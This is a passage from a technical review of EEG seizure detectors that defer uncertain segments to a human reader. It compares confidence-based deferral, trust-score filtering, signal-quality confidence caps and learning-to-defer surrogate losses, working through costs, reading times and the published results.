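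### How the scheme chooses what to defer

A reader can't do much with an isolated 2-second segment, so Becker and colleagues defer longer segments, or blocks, of at least 5 minutes. The scheme works as follows:

1. The detector classifies every 2-second segment and raises a 10-second seizure flag wherever more than 7 of 10 consecutive segments are positive.
2. The program places each flag in the middle of a 5-minute block and merges any two of these blocks that lie less than 5 minutes apart. It then cuts the rest of the recording into 5-minute blocks, with some longer ones at the boundaries.
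3. Every block that contains a flag goes to the reader.
4. For each of the other blocks, the program picks out the 5% of 2-second segments with the lowest confidence scores and averages those scores.
5. It ranks these blocks within each patient's recording and defers the lowest-ranked ones until it reaches the chosen deferral rate, which is the same for every patient.

A seizure counts as found if at least 10 seconds of it fall inside a deferred block.

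The fourth step bases the score on only the 15 or so least confident of the about 300 overlapping 2-second segments in a 5-minute block. Vandecasteele, De Cooman and colleagues (2020), who built the clear-pattern detector, reported in *Visual seizure annotation and automated seizure detection using behind-the-ear electroencephalographic channels* that the median seizure in these recordings lasted 50 seconds. An average over the whole block would therefore consist mostly of ordinary EEG from before and after the seizure. Becker and colleagues tried averaging several percentages of the segments. The best values were between 1% and 10%, and averaging all the segments gave the worst results.

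Becker and colleagues ran the scheme with two confidence scores, the distance from the support vector machine's boundary and the trust score, which compares distances to known examples of each class. Distance did slightly better for the clear-pattern detector, and trust scores for the whole-seizure detector. A few seizures account for the difference, and the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from it.

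### What the reader's time buys

The last column below converts deferral rates into reading time, assuming that reading time is proportional to the length of the EEG. *The Power of ECG in Semi-Automated Seizure Detection* (Bhagubai, Vandecasteele and colleagues, 2023) reports that two readers took about 56 minutes to mark the seizures in one full day of behind-the-ear EEG from the same project, without help from an algorithm.

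| Detector | Deferral rate | Detection sensitivity | EEG to read per day | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-pattern | 1% (flagged blocks only) | about 64% | 14 min | under 1 min |
| Clear-pattern | 11% | 89% | 2.6 h | 6 min |
| Clear-pattern | 36% | 99% | 8.6 h | 20 min |
| Clear-pattern | 50% | 100% | 12 h | 28 min |
| Whole-seizure | 4.5% (flagged blocks only) | about 83% | 1.1 h | 3 min |
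| Whole-seizure | 9% | 90% | 2.2 h | 5 min |
| Whole-seizure | 38% | 99% | 9.1 h | 21 min |
| Whole-seizure | 62% | 100% | 14.9 h | 35 min |

Becker and colleagues assume that reading a full day takes one to two hours, which would make these times up to about twice as long. The real times would probably be somewhat longer still, because the deferred EEG comes in pieces and the reader needs a moment to get oriented in each one. There are around 20 pieces per day of recording at a 10% deferral rate and about 45 at 50%. When Bhagubai and colleagues had readers check only the flags, with about 43 false ones a day, it took around 8 minutes, or 11 seconds per flag. At that rate, the interruptions could add as much as 4 minutes at 10% deferral and 8 minutes at 50%.

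The two detectors start 19 percentage points apart in sensitivity, but both reach roughly 90% when about a tenth of the data is deferred. The whole-seizure detector's higher starting sensitivity therefore matters little once a reader is available.

Deferring blocks at random would improve average performance under Becker and colleagues' scoring, which credits the reader with every seizure in a deferred block, although they write that performance would stay constant. A random tenth of the unflagged EEG should contain about a tenth of the missed seizures, so deferring it would raise the clear-pattern detector's sensitivity from 64% to about 68%. Deferring the least confident tenth raised it to 89%. That tenth therefore contained roughly 70% of the seizures this detector missed, which is a strong result for such a simple rule.

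The remaining misses are much more expensive to find. A rough estimate for the clear-pattern detector treats the average sensitivities as shares of the 114 seizures and applies the same reading speed to all 220 days:

- Raising the deferral rate from 1% to 11% finds about 28 more seizures for about 20 hours of reading, or 45 minutes per seizure.
- Raising it from 11% to 36% finds about 11 more, at nearly 5 hours per seizure.
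- Raising it from 36% to 50% finds one more seizure and takes about 29 hours.

A hospital willing to spend an hour of reading to find one more seizure should stop soon after the first of these steps. The second might be worthwhile for a drug trial that needs an exact count. The third is hard to justify in any setting, because a reader could review a month of another person's EEG in the same 29 hours.

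### The detector only ever rules seizures out

Becker and colleagues in effect remove the upper of the two thresholds in the first view's cost model. Every flag goes to the reader, and a seizure is counted only after the reader confirms it. The detector decides alone only when it classifies a block as containing no seizure.

The false detection rate drops to zero as soon as the reader receives the flagged blocks because Becker and colleagues assume that the reader rejects every false flag. The zero is therefore not evidence of how well the detector works. The design is still sensible, because the flagged blocks make up only 1% to 4.5% of the data and checking them takes little work.

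All the remaining errors are seizures in blocks that nobody reads. At an 11% deferral rate, the clear-pattern detector rules out about 196 days of EEG, which contain 12 or 13 seizures. That is one missed seizure every 16 days, or one in about 4,500 five-minute blocks. The detector still misses one seizure in nine, even though its error rate per block is close to zero.

If misses are the only possible error, the ideal score for an unflagged block is the probability that it contains a seizure. Distance from the boundary only approximates this, because it treats both sides of the boundary alike. For example, a block could contain six confidently positive 2-second segments in a row, which is too few for a flag. Because the detector is confident about them, they don't count among the 5% of segments that decide whether the block goes to the reader. In practice, such a block probably also contains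 some segments near the boundary, which would make it more likely to go to the reader anyway. Ranking blocks by their most seizure-like segments would not depend on those segments being present.

Becker and colleagues mention that one could instead adjust the detector's threshold until it flags every seizure and then defer only the flagged segments, but they did not test this against their ranking. Results from Bhagubai and colleagues suggest that it would be competitive. Their detector combined behind-the-ear EEG with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and raised a flag if either signal looked like a seizure. It flagged 196 of 221 seizures (89%) from the same project, and checking the flags took about 8 minutes per day of recording. This is close to what confidence-based deferral achieves at 11% deferral, and the detector was tested on a harder set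 of seizures, although it needs the extra signal.

### What the 90% and 100% leave out

The largest qualification is that Becker and colleagues kept only 114 of the 182 seizures (63%), the ones a neurologist had recognised on the behind-the-ear EEG. Vandecasteele and colleagues had shown the neurologist 10-minute segments, each with a seizure or a false detection in the middle. If a reader can't recognise the other 68 seizures either, a system with "perfect" sensitivity would find 63% of the seizures that showed up on the full EEG. With 11% of the data deferred, the system would find about 56%. That is the top of the range that patients reported themselves in the hospital diary studies (44% to 56%), though a reader's count should contain fewer false entries.

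Deferral can fail even when the detector works. The clear-pattern detector flagged 14 of the other 68 seizures. The scheme would send these flags to a reader, but the neurologist had already looked at those stretches and had not recognised a seizure.

The assumption of a perfect reader is more plausible for the 114 seizures that count, because one neurologist had recognised all of them. But the neurologist knew where in each segment to look, and a reader with hours of deferred EEG would not. When Bhagubai and colleagues had two readers check flags on EEG alone, the readers' average sensitivity was 59.1%. A later section calculates how errors of that size would affect these results.

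The scheme also needs a finished recording, because the least confident 11% of a patient's blocks can't be identified until the last block has been recorded. For a live alarm, the developer would have to fix a confidence threshold beforehand. The deferral rate would then vary between patients and from day to day, and a restless patient might have most of a day deferred.

Becker and colleagues also chose the deferral rates after seeing the results. They computed the sensitivity at every deferral rate and picked the rates where it reached about 90%, 99% and 100%. They chose the 5% in the fourth step from curves on the same patients. A hospital has to set its deferral rate before it knows where the seizures are, and the study doesn't show that 50% would be enough for the next patient. The third view covers how many seizures it would take to guarantee that.

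The 100% figures are especially fragile because, as Becker and colleagues point out, a single seizure separates 99% from 100%. The clear-pattern detector needed a deferral rate of 50% to catch its last seizure and the whole-seizure detector needed 62%, but a different group of patients could easily have reversed that order. The figures around 90% are based on more seizures, so they deserve more weight.

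Finally, all the recordings came from one hospital, with hospital amplifiers and electrodes glued to the skin. In *A multicenter, video-EEG-based validation of a multimodal wearable device*, Swinnen, Bhagubai and colleagues (2026) trained the detector that combines EEG and ECG on the Leuven recordings, then tested it on 192 adults in several European hospitals who used a wearable device. It flagged 447 of 616 seizures, or 73%, and its false detections rose from about 43 a day to about 149. They did not test deferral by confidence, but a detector that loses this much accuracy on new patients would probably also be worse at ranking their blocks by confidence.

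Becker and colleagues write that clinics could adopt the scheme once a deferral rate of 5% to 10% is enough for perfect sensitivity. At the reading speed used above, that would mean 3 to 6 minutes of reading per day of recording. Their two detectors needed to defer at least five times as much. They suggest better detectors, additional signals, blocks of variable length, and training the detector and the deferral rule together, as the second view proposes.

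Perfect sensitivity may be the wrong target, though, because the result then depends on the one or two most unusual seizures in a dataset. A target of about 95% sensitivity at 10% deferral would be easier to measure. Reaching it would also be far better than relying on a diary, provided that the 95% covered all seizures and was measured with real readers.

### Low-trust filtering

Low-trust filtering acts earlier, on the ten 2-second segments behind each possible flag. Normally all ten count equally, including any spoiled by muscle noise. With filtering, the program drops the least trusted segments, using the same percentage for every patient, and then applies a new rule. If it has dropped fewer than five of the ten, it raises a flag when more than 70% of the rest are positive. If it has dropped five or more, it raises a flag when at least four of the five most trusted segments are positive.

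Becker and colleagues illustrate this with a stretch of seizure-free EEG in which 8 of 10 segments were positive, enough for a false flag. Seven of those eight had low trust scores. Filtering them out left only three segments, so the program used the five most trusted instead. Three of those five (60%) were positive, and the flag disappeared.

Filtering can also create a flag. Seven positive segments out of ten are not enough, but if the program drops one of the three negative ones, the share rises to seven out of nine, or 78%, which is enough. Becker and colleagues' supplement includes an example of a detection that appeared only after filtering.

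Becker and colleagues used data from other patients to choose the percentage of segments to drop, which they had not done for the deferral rates. They split the 54 patients into six groups and chose each group's percentage using the other five. They calculated trust scores from two sets of seizure examples, one of clear 10-second patterns and one of whole seizures, and also tried filtering by the detector's confidence.

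| Detector | Score used for filtering | Detection sensitivity | False detections per 24 h | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-pattern | No filtering | 64.1% | 2.9 | 38.9% |
| Clear-pattern | Detector's own confidence | 64.1% | 5.4 | 38.7% |
| Clear-pattern | Trust, clear patterns | 63.8% | 1.7 | 48.6% |
| Clear-pattern | Trust, whole seizures | 71.4% | 2.3 | 50.8% |
| Whole-seizure | No filtering | 83.0% | 17.2 | 12.6% |
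| Whole-seizure | Detector's own confidence | 83.0% | 31.6 | 12.6% |
| Whole-seizure | Trust, whole seizures | 81.9% | 10.6 | 20.3% |
| Whole-seizure | Trust, clear patterns | 81.6% | 9.8 | 23.8% |

Filtering out segments with low trust scores reduced false detections by 21% to 43%, a statistically significant drop in all four cases. Sensitivity rose significantly in one case and fell slightly, but not significantly, in the other three. The best version for the clear-pattern detector removed only about 2% of all 2-second segments. Filtering had no pronounced effect on how quickly seizures were detected. Computing a trust score took less than 2 milliseconds on a laptop, so the method could run live if the developer set the trust threshold beforehand.

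### Why trust scores helped and the detector's own confidence did not

The detector's confidence depends on a segment's distance from the decision boundary. The sign of that distance already determines whether the segment is positive, so using confidence as a filter adds little information. Confidence is also a poor guide to noise, because a burst of muscle activity can lie far on the seizure side of the boundary and so receive high confidence. Filtering by confidence keeps such segments and may even drop the low-confidence negative ones next to them, which makes a false flag more likely.

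The trust score compares each segment with the examples themselves. A positive segment that closely resembles some stretch of seizure-free EEG from another patient gets a low trust score, however far it lies from the boundary. The two scores ranked the segments quite differently. Becker and colleagues found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.17 between them, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. At 0.16, the two scores put a random pair of segments in the same order only 58% of the time. The useful gain in the sleep study by Song and colleagues also came from adding a second model that processed the signal differently.

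Part of the advantage may come from more data. Vandecasteele and colleagues had trained the clear-pattern detector on 100 seizure-free 2-second segments per patient. For the trust scores, Becker and colleagues drew 100 one-minute segments per patient, which makes 3,000 two-second ones. A set 30 times as large is much more likely to contain a similar burst of noise. Nearly every positive segment would also have some seizure-free example close by, which would lower the trust in positive segments generally and remove both true and false detections. That would fit the results, which showed many fewer false detections and, in three of four cases, slightly fewer true ones. Retraining the detector on the larger set would show how much of the advantage remains. Becker and colleagues found it difficult to determine what low-trust segments have in common, for example whether most of them are noisy.

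The harm from filtering by the detector's own confidence is less certain than the table suggests. False detections almost doubled, which should have lowered precision, but precision barely changed. Precision covers only patients with seizures, so the extra false detections may have come mainly from the 12 patients without seizures, or the two measures may have counted repeated detections differently. The safe conclusion is that this kind of filtering did not help.

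### What nobody sees after filtering

A reader who receives a doubtful block can still find the seizure in it. When filtering removes a flag, the block is no longer sent to the reader automatically, and if the clinic reviews only flagged blocks, nobody will look at it. In effect, the detector abstains on some 2-second segments and then decides without them. The average loss of sensitivity was small but uneven. With trust scores based on clear patterns, the clear-pattern detector's median sensitivity per patient fell from 100% to 83.3%, although the mean hardly changed.

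An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Becker and colleagues objected that both methods sounded like "cherry picking", because they improve the results by setting difficult data aside. This is mostly unfair to deferral, since sensitivity is measured over the whole recording and a person reads the deferred part. The published abstract also states that the human expert "performs perfectly", which the first version did not make clear. The objection is stronger against filtering, although the detector still gives an answer for every 10-second stretch and the results include any seizures it missed.

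Whether filtering is worth the risk of losing a seizure depends on how the flags are used. If a person checks them, cutting the whole-seizure detector's false detections from 17.2 to 9.8 a day saves less than a minute and a half of daily reading, at 11 seconds per flag, which is a small benefit for that risk. If the flags set off an alarm at a patient's bedside, seven fewer false alarms a day is a real improvement. A combined system could also cancel the flag on a low-trust block but defer the block to the reader, who would then see it at lower priority instead of never.

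### Judging the signal instead of the prediction

Another way to handle noise is to measure signal quality directly and restrict the detector when the quality is poor. Vandecasteele and colleagues removed 2-second segments whose average amplitude was above 150 microvolts, which usually means an artifact, or below 13, which means only background activity. *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices* describes a more complex method that combines a seizure detector with a second model that recognises artifacts. This reduced false alarms by up to 96%.

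Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSP-REQA*, built quality into the confidence score itself. Their system tries to predict seizures up to 30 minutes before they start, so that an implanted stimulator could act. For every 10-second segment, one network estimates the probability *p* that a seizure is coming, and a smaller one estimates the signal quality *q* between 0 and 1. The system then computes its confidence *c*:

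- If *q* is above 0.8, *c* = *p*.
- If *q* is above 0.5 and at most 0.8, *c* = *p* × *q*^1.5.
- If *q* is 0.5 or less, *c* is the smaller of *p* × *q* and 0.3, and the system raises a quality warning.

It issues an alert only if the confidence *c* is at least 0.6. With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.9, *c* is 0.95, so it issues an alert. If *p* stays the same and *q* drops to 0.7, *c* is 0.56 and there is no alert. When *q* is below about 0.71, it can't issue an alert even if *p* is 1.

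Chen and colleagues compared this rule with ordinary calibration. In the 10% of segments with the worst signal, the highest confidence was 0.995 without calibration, 0.943 after temperature scaling, 0.815 with a method that used both *p* and *q* to fit the confidence to the data, and 0.3 with the cap. The cap and the fitted method were about equally well calibrated overall. So a model can be well calibrated on average and still be very confident about a few segments of noise, which is a good argument for a hard limit where a false alarm would trigger unnecessary stimulation.

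The quality score is harder to assess. It correlated well with an independent measure of signal quality (0.67) and hardly at all with *p* (0.04), as it should. But the training objective involves only *p*, and *q* is used only afterwards, so it is unclear how the smaller network could have learned to recognise poor signals. In the paper's example patient, *q* stayed near 0.5. At that value *c* cannot exceed about 0.36, so the system could never have issued an alert, although Chen and colleagues describe it as letting sustained high predictions through.

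For seizure detection, a cap like this has the same danger as filtering. A low *c* produces the output "monitor" whether the EEG is clean and quiet or too noisy to judge. Only the quality warning distinguishes these cases, and Chen and colleagues do not assign anyone to respond to it. If no one responds, the system has abstained. This could happen during a seizure, because a seizure that shakes the electrodes could lower the quality score.

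Sending the noisy segments to a reader would turn the abstention into deferral, but it might not help much. In the study by Swinnen and colleagues, artifacts obscured the wearable EEG during 189 of the 616 seizures. A reader who checked the detector's flags, and who also had movement and heart signals, identified 14 of these 189, compared with 175 of the 245 seizures that had a clear pattern. Swinnen and colleagues suggest monitoring the electrodes' contact with the skin throughout the recording, so that somebody can correct a poor signal while the patient is still wearing the device. If an electrode is loose, reattaching it promptly would help more than having a neurologist review the recording later.

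## The second view: learn the deferral rule from the reader's own errors

Chow's rule assigns every deferral the same penalty, which amounts to assuming the reader is equally reliable on every case. Supporters of the second view drop this assumption and have the system learn which cases the reader tends to misread.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued for this approach in *Predict Responsibly* and called it "learning to defer". Their example is melanoma, a skin cancer that sometimes lacks its usual pigment. Suppose a model is unreliable on unpigmented melanomas, so a rule based on its confidence would send them all to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. For an illness the doctor knows well, the system should defer even when the model is fairly confident.

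### The loss of the whole system

Ordinary training minimises the model's own errors. Madras and colleagues instead minimise the errors of the model and the human together. For each case, let *s* be 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model decides. The system loss is the sum, over all cases, of

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × (human's loss + γ),

where γ is a fixed charge for the human's time. Ordinary rejection uses the same formula with a constant in place of the human's loss. It is therefore a special case: if the human's loss has the same value α on every case, the two objectives are identical, with a penalty of α + γ per deferral.

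The reader doesn't have to be perfect for this to hold. If the reader has a 10% chance of error on every case, every deferral is equally likely to end in an error. When all errors count the same, learning from the reader's errors can help only if the reader makes more of them on some cases than on others.

With unequal costs, even a reader who errs at random changes the rule. Take the costs used for the first view: 1 for a review, 100 for a missed seizure and 5 for a false alarm. Suppose the reader misses 20% of the seizures in deferred segments and wrongly reports a seizure in 1% of the rest. If *p* is the probability of a seizure, deferring now costs 1 + 20*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) on average. With a perfect reader, the detector should defer when *p* is between 0.01 and 0.80. With this reader, the band shrinks to between 0.013 and 0.16. Above 0.16 the detector should record a seizure itself,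 because the reader would overrule one true detection in five. (This assumes that the hospital acts on the reader's verdict alone.)

Two thresholds on *p* are still enough here, so a developer who knew the reader's error rates could adjust the first view's thresholds. A learned rule is needed when the reader's error rates differ between segments with the same *p*.

### Three simulated decision-makers

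Madras and colleagues tested their method on two public datasets, one for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend and one for predicting whether a patient has serious additional illnesses. Real human decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated the human with a second classifier that had information the model lacked, such as whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently. The simulated human was wrong on 24% of defendants, compared with 29% for the model, and on 16% of patients, compared with 21%.

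They compared learning to defer with ordinary rejection for three kinds of human. With the accurate human just described, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They measured fairness by the gap in error rates between two groups of people, and most of the improvement was in fairness. When they made the human strongly biased against one group, the system learned to defer less often overall and at different rates for the two groups, which partly offset the bias.

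The inconsistent human most resembles a reader with strengths and weaknesses. The researchers reversed 30% of the human's answers for one subgroup, younger defendants or male patients, which made the human less accurate overall than the model. Learning to defer was more accurate than rejection at every deferral rate, and the best combined systems beat both the model and the human alone. The system learned to send the human more cases from the subgroup the human judged more reliably and fewer from the other. A version with two thresholds on the model's score could not do this, because the score doesn't show which subgroup a person belongs to.

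These results show that the method can find a weakness the researchers deliberately introduced. Reversing answers for everyone below a certain age creates a very simple pattern of errors, and a real reader's errors are probably much harder to predict.

### Deferral as an extra class

The system loss is hard to minimise directly. A small change to the network's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust them. Developers therefore train the network with a surrogate loss, a function that is easy to minimise and stands in for the error they want to reduce. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, leads to the optimal rule.

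*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the first consistent surrogate loss for this problem with any number of classes. Mozannar and Sontag also tried a loss modelled on the one from Madras and colleagues and proved that it is not consistent. In one experiment, the model trained with that loss never deferred, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same.

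If every error costs 1 and consulting the reader is free, the optimal rule is to choose the most probable class and to defer if

P(reader is right) ≥ probability of the most probable class,

where both probabilities are for the case at hand. To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. A network for K classes gets K + 1 softmax outputs, written *q*. The surrogate loss for a training case with true class *y* is

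−log *q*_y − [reader was right] × log *q*_defer,

where the bracket is 1 if the reader was right and 0 otherwise. The first term raises the output for the true class, as in ordinary training. The second raises the output for deferral, but only on cases the reader got right. Training needs no record of which wrong answer the reader gave.

To see why minimising this loss recovers the optimal rule, take all the cases that look like a given case *x*. The average loss over them is a weighted sum of −log *q* terms. The weight on each class is its probability, and the weight on deferral is the probability that the reader is right. When the outputs must add up to one, such a sum is smallest if they are proportional to their weights. The class probabilities add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + P(reader is right), and the best outputs are

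*q*_k = P(class k) / [1 + P(reader is right)]

*q*_defer = P(reader is right) / [1 + P(reader is right)].

Every output has the same denominator, so the largest output belongs to the option most likely to be correct.

Suppose a segment has a probability of 0.8 of containing no seizure and 0.2 of containing one. If the reader is right about such segments 70% of the time, the denominator is 1.7 and the outputs are 0.47 for no seizure, 0.12 for seizure and 0.41 for deferral. The model classifies the segment as no seizure, at only 80% confidence, because that output is the largest.

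| Reader is right | Output for "no seizure" | Output for "seizure" | Output for deferral | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 | Model |
| 70% of the time | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.41 | Model |
| 90% of the time | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.47 | Reader |

Seizure detection also needs unequal costs, and Mozannar and Sontag prove consistency for a more general version of the loss that allows them. For each training case, an option's weight is the highest cost among the options minus that option's own cost. With the costs above, a seizure that the reader missed costs 100 if the detector records "no seizure", 0 if it records "seizure" and 101 if it defers, so the weights are 1, 101 and 0. If the reader found the seizure, deferring costs 1 instead of 101, and the weights are 0, 100 and 99. On average, the option with the lowest expected cost gets the largest weight, and therefore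 the largest output.

### Why a separately trained classifier can fail

A developer could also train two separate networks, one to classify the cases and one to predict whether the human will be right, and defer whenever the human's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. This method is also consistent. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then learns nothing about the human, so it uses some of its limited capacity on cases the human will decide.

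In their example, the data contain two groups of cases. The human classifies the larger group perfectly, using a complicated boundary and some information that the model doesn't have. A straight line separates the two classes in the smaller group. The classifier can use only one straight line, and a line fitted to all the data separates the classes in neither group. The best system uses one line to tell the groups apart, defers the larger group to the human, and uses the classifier's line to separate the classes in the smaller group.

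They generated 200 random datasets of this kind. Joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 9.1. But they got this gain only with a modified loss that ignores the true class whenever the human is right, and their consistency theorem doesn't cover that loss. The original surrogate did no better than separate training, because it still trained the classifier to fit every case.

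Mozannar and Sontag also compared joint and separate training on images and text. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10H adds labels from about fifty people for each CIFAR-10 test image.

| Task | Human expert | Accuracy with joint training | Accuracy with separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images | Simulated: perfect on five classes, guesses on the rest | 70.1% | 62.3% |
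| CIFAR-10H | Answers drawn from real people's labels | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Offensive tweets | Simulated: less accurate on one dialect | 92.9% | 92.4% |

With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the average advantage of joint training shrank to about one percentage point. Joint training seems to help most when training data are scarce, as they are for seizures.

The CIFAR-10H result is the only one based on real people's answers, and it is less impressive than it looks. The jointly trained system was 1.2 points more accurate than the separately trained one, but it deferred 48% of the images rather than 21%, so it needed more than twice as much human work. The simulated average person was right 95.2% of the time, so separate training achieved about the same accuracy as people labelling every image, with a fifth of the labour.

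The medical experiment used chest X-rays and fixed the coverage, which makes the comparison fairer. The simulated radiologist was always right if the X-ray showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag measured the AUROC, the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a condition than to one without it. At the best coverage for each method, joint training beat separate training by 0.016 to 0.043 on the five conditions. Deferral based only on the classifier's confidence did worst. Most X-rays were negative for each condition, so the classifier was very confident in its negative answers and never deferred them, even when they were wrong. A seizure detector could easily have the same problem, which a later section examines. When the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on all X-rays, predicting the radiologist's errors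 separately gave no advantage over using only the classifier's confidence, as the theory implies.

### Deferral outputs that are not probabilities

A hospital might want to know how likely the reader is to be right about a particular segment. In theory, this probability is *q*_defer / (1 − *q*_defer). In the example above, 0.41 / 0.59 is about 0.7, the correct value. But the softmax function allows *q*_defer to exceed one half, and an output of 0.6 would mean that the reader is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, identified this problem and proposed a separate yes-or-no output for each class and for deferral, so that each estimate stays between 0 and 1. They prove that the resulting loss is also consistent. However, the class probabilities no longer have to add up to one, and the method may do badly when one class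 is very rare, as seizures are.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, reply that the problem comes from losses that treat deferral symmetrically with the classes, not from softmax itself. Only one class can be true, but "this is a seizure" and "the reader will be right" can both be true. The paper's asymmetric loss keeps softmax and still gives valid probabilities.

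If the system only has to choose the best option for each case, inaccurate probabilities do no harm as long as the largest output is the right one. They matter when the reader's time is limited. To meet a fixed coverage, Mozannar and Sontag sort cases by the deferral output minus the largest class output, both taken before the softmax. For a perfectly trained network, this amounts to sorting by the ratio of the reader's chance of being right to the model's. But the number of errors a deferral prevents on average depends on the difference between these chances. Suppose the reader has a 60% chance of being right on one segment and the model has a 50% chance, while on another segment their chances are 95% and 80%. The ratios are 1.20 and 1.19, so the system would defer the first segment sooner, even though deferring the second prevents an average of 0.15 errors and deferring the first prevents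 only 0.10. Sorting by the difference requires good estimates of both probabilities.

### Underfitting, and deferral to several readers

Adding a deferral option can also make the classifier itself worse. If the model and the reader are both always right about some kind of case, the ideal output for the true class is only one half, because the other half goes to deferral. Narasimhan and colleagues noticed in 2022 that classifiers trained this way can underfit, meaning they fail to learn patterns the data would support, and proposed a correction to apply after training.

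The problem grows with the number of experts. With several experts, the optimal rule is to find the one most likely to be right and defer to that expert if this chance is higher than the probability of the most probable class. The usual surrogate adds one deferral output per expert and one term to the loss for every expert who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a case eight experts all get right can have up to nine times the weight in training of a case they all get wrong. The classifier therefore learns least from the cases where no expert can help. The outputs also shrink. With three readers who are each right 70% of the time, the denominator in the earlier example rises from 1.7 to 3.1, and the output for "no seizure" falls from 0.47 to 0.26. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) concludes that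 underfitting is inherent with several experts but occurs with one expert only under additional assumptions, so it is less of a concern for a hospital with a single reader on duty.

Montreuil and colleagues propose to separate the two tasks. Their network has one softmax for the classes and a separate output between 0 and 1 for each expert, which estimates the chance that the expert is right. In the example with three readers, the ideal outputs are 0.8 and 0.2 for the classes and 0.7 for each reader. Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills overlapped heavily. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

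| Training method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Decoupled outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 90.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| Deferral as extra classes | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
| Linear loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Only the decoupled method did better than using no experts, by about one point, but the experiment was designed to expose the weaknesses of the other methods. The choice of loss mattered much less in a test that used people's actual answers from CIFAR-10H and a fixed pretrained network, where the decoupled method reached 96.2% and treating deferral as extra classes reached about 95.6%.

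The linear loss in the last row, from Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), has the strongest guarantees. A consistent loss leads to the optimal rule if the model can represent any function, but real models can't. With a limited model, the surrogate from Mozannar and Sontag may fail to find a system that makes no errors even when one exists. Mao and colleagues prove that minimizing their loss does find such a system, given a mild condition on the model, and that the loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, its classifier was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes. The guarantees describe the minimum of the loss, and training may never reach it. Montreuil and colleagues say the failure occurs because training corrects the network only very weakly when it is badly wrong.

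The success of decoupling also weakens the case for joint training. If the classifier and the expert outputs use separate networks, the decoupled loss splits into two independent tasks, training an ordinary classifier and training a predictor of each expert's errors. This is essentially the separate training that Mozannar and Sontag argued against. When Montreuil and colleagues tested the loss on photographs of clothing, sharing layers between the two tasks raised accuracy from about 95.5% to 95.9%. Separate training is probably good enough for a large network with plenty of data, and it is easier to check. Joint training remains attractive for small models, like the support vector machines in the behind-the-ear study.

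### Too few answers from the reader

All these methods need cases for which the developer knows both the correct answer and the reader's answer. Collecting the reader's answers takes a lot of time for EEG. One person working at the speed measured on behind-the-ear EEG, 56 minutes for each day of recording, would need about 205 hours to read the 220 days that Becker and colleagues used.

One remedy is to add the deferral rule to a finished classifier. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with a fixed model and one expert, finding the best rule reduces to an ordinary two-class problem of predicting which is right when exactly one of them is. The other cases don't affect the rule, because the system is equally right or wrong whichever decides. This makes the task simpler, but it also means that few cases are useful for learning when to defer. If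 the model is right 95% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right in only 14% of cases.

A learned rule may also fall back to using the classifier's confidence alone. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) finds that this can happen when a small model passes hard cases to a larger one whose outputs are hard to predict. The same should hold for a human reader, so if nothing in the EEG helps predict the reader's mistakes, the second view reduces to the first. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) connects the two views formally through a family of losses. One version reproduces Chow's rule, and another also takes the expert's performance into account.

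A second remedy is to predict people's errors on the images they didn't label. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had people's labels for only 5,000 of the 55,000 training images. They trained a network on those to predict when a person would be wrong, then used its predictions for the remaining images. This gave an accuracy of 96.3%, only slightly higher than the 96.0% from training the deferral part on the 5,000 images alone.

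A third option is to ask experts for fewer answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that asks at most one expert about each training case, for which the developer already knows the correct label. The algorithm keeps a set of deferral rules that fit the answers so far. For each case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask that expert if the rules disagree about the case. On ten public datasets with simulated experts, it was about as accurate as asking every expert about every case, with less than 40% of the queries on two-class problems and less than 30% on the others. Much of that saving comes from the limit of one expert per case, which halves the queries when there are two experts. With a single reader, the saving might be closer to a quarter.

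Pooling answers from many people would also help. Madras and colleagues suggest that people's decisions follow common trends, so a rule trained on some decision-makers could work for others. That would suit a hospital where staff rotate, but the rule would miss how individual readers differ. *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning* (2021) instead adapted a general system to individuals. The adaptation helped in some situations but did not consistently improve the model's accuracy for real experts.

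### Readers whose accuracy changes

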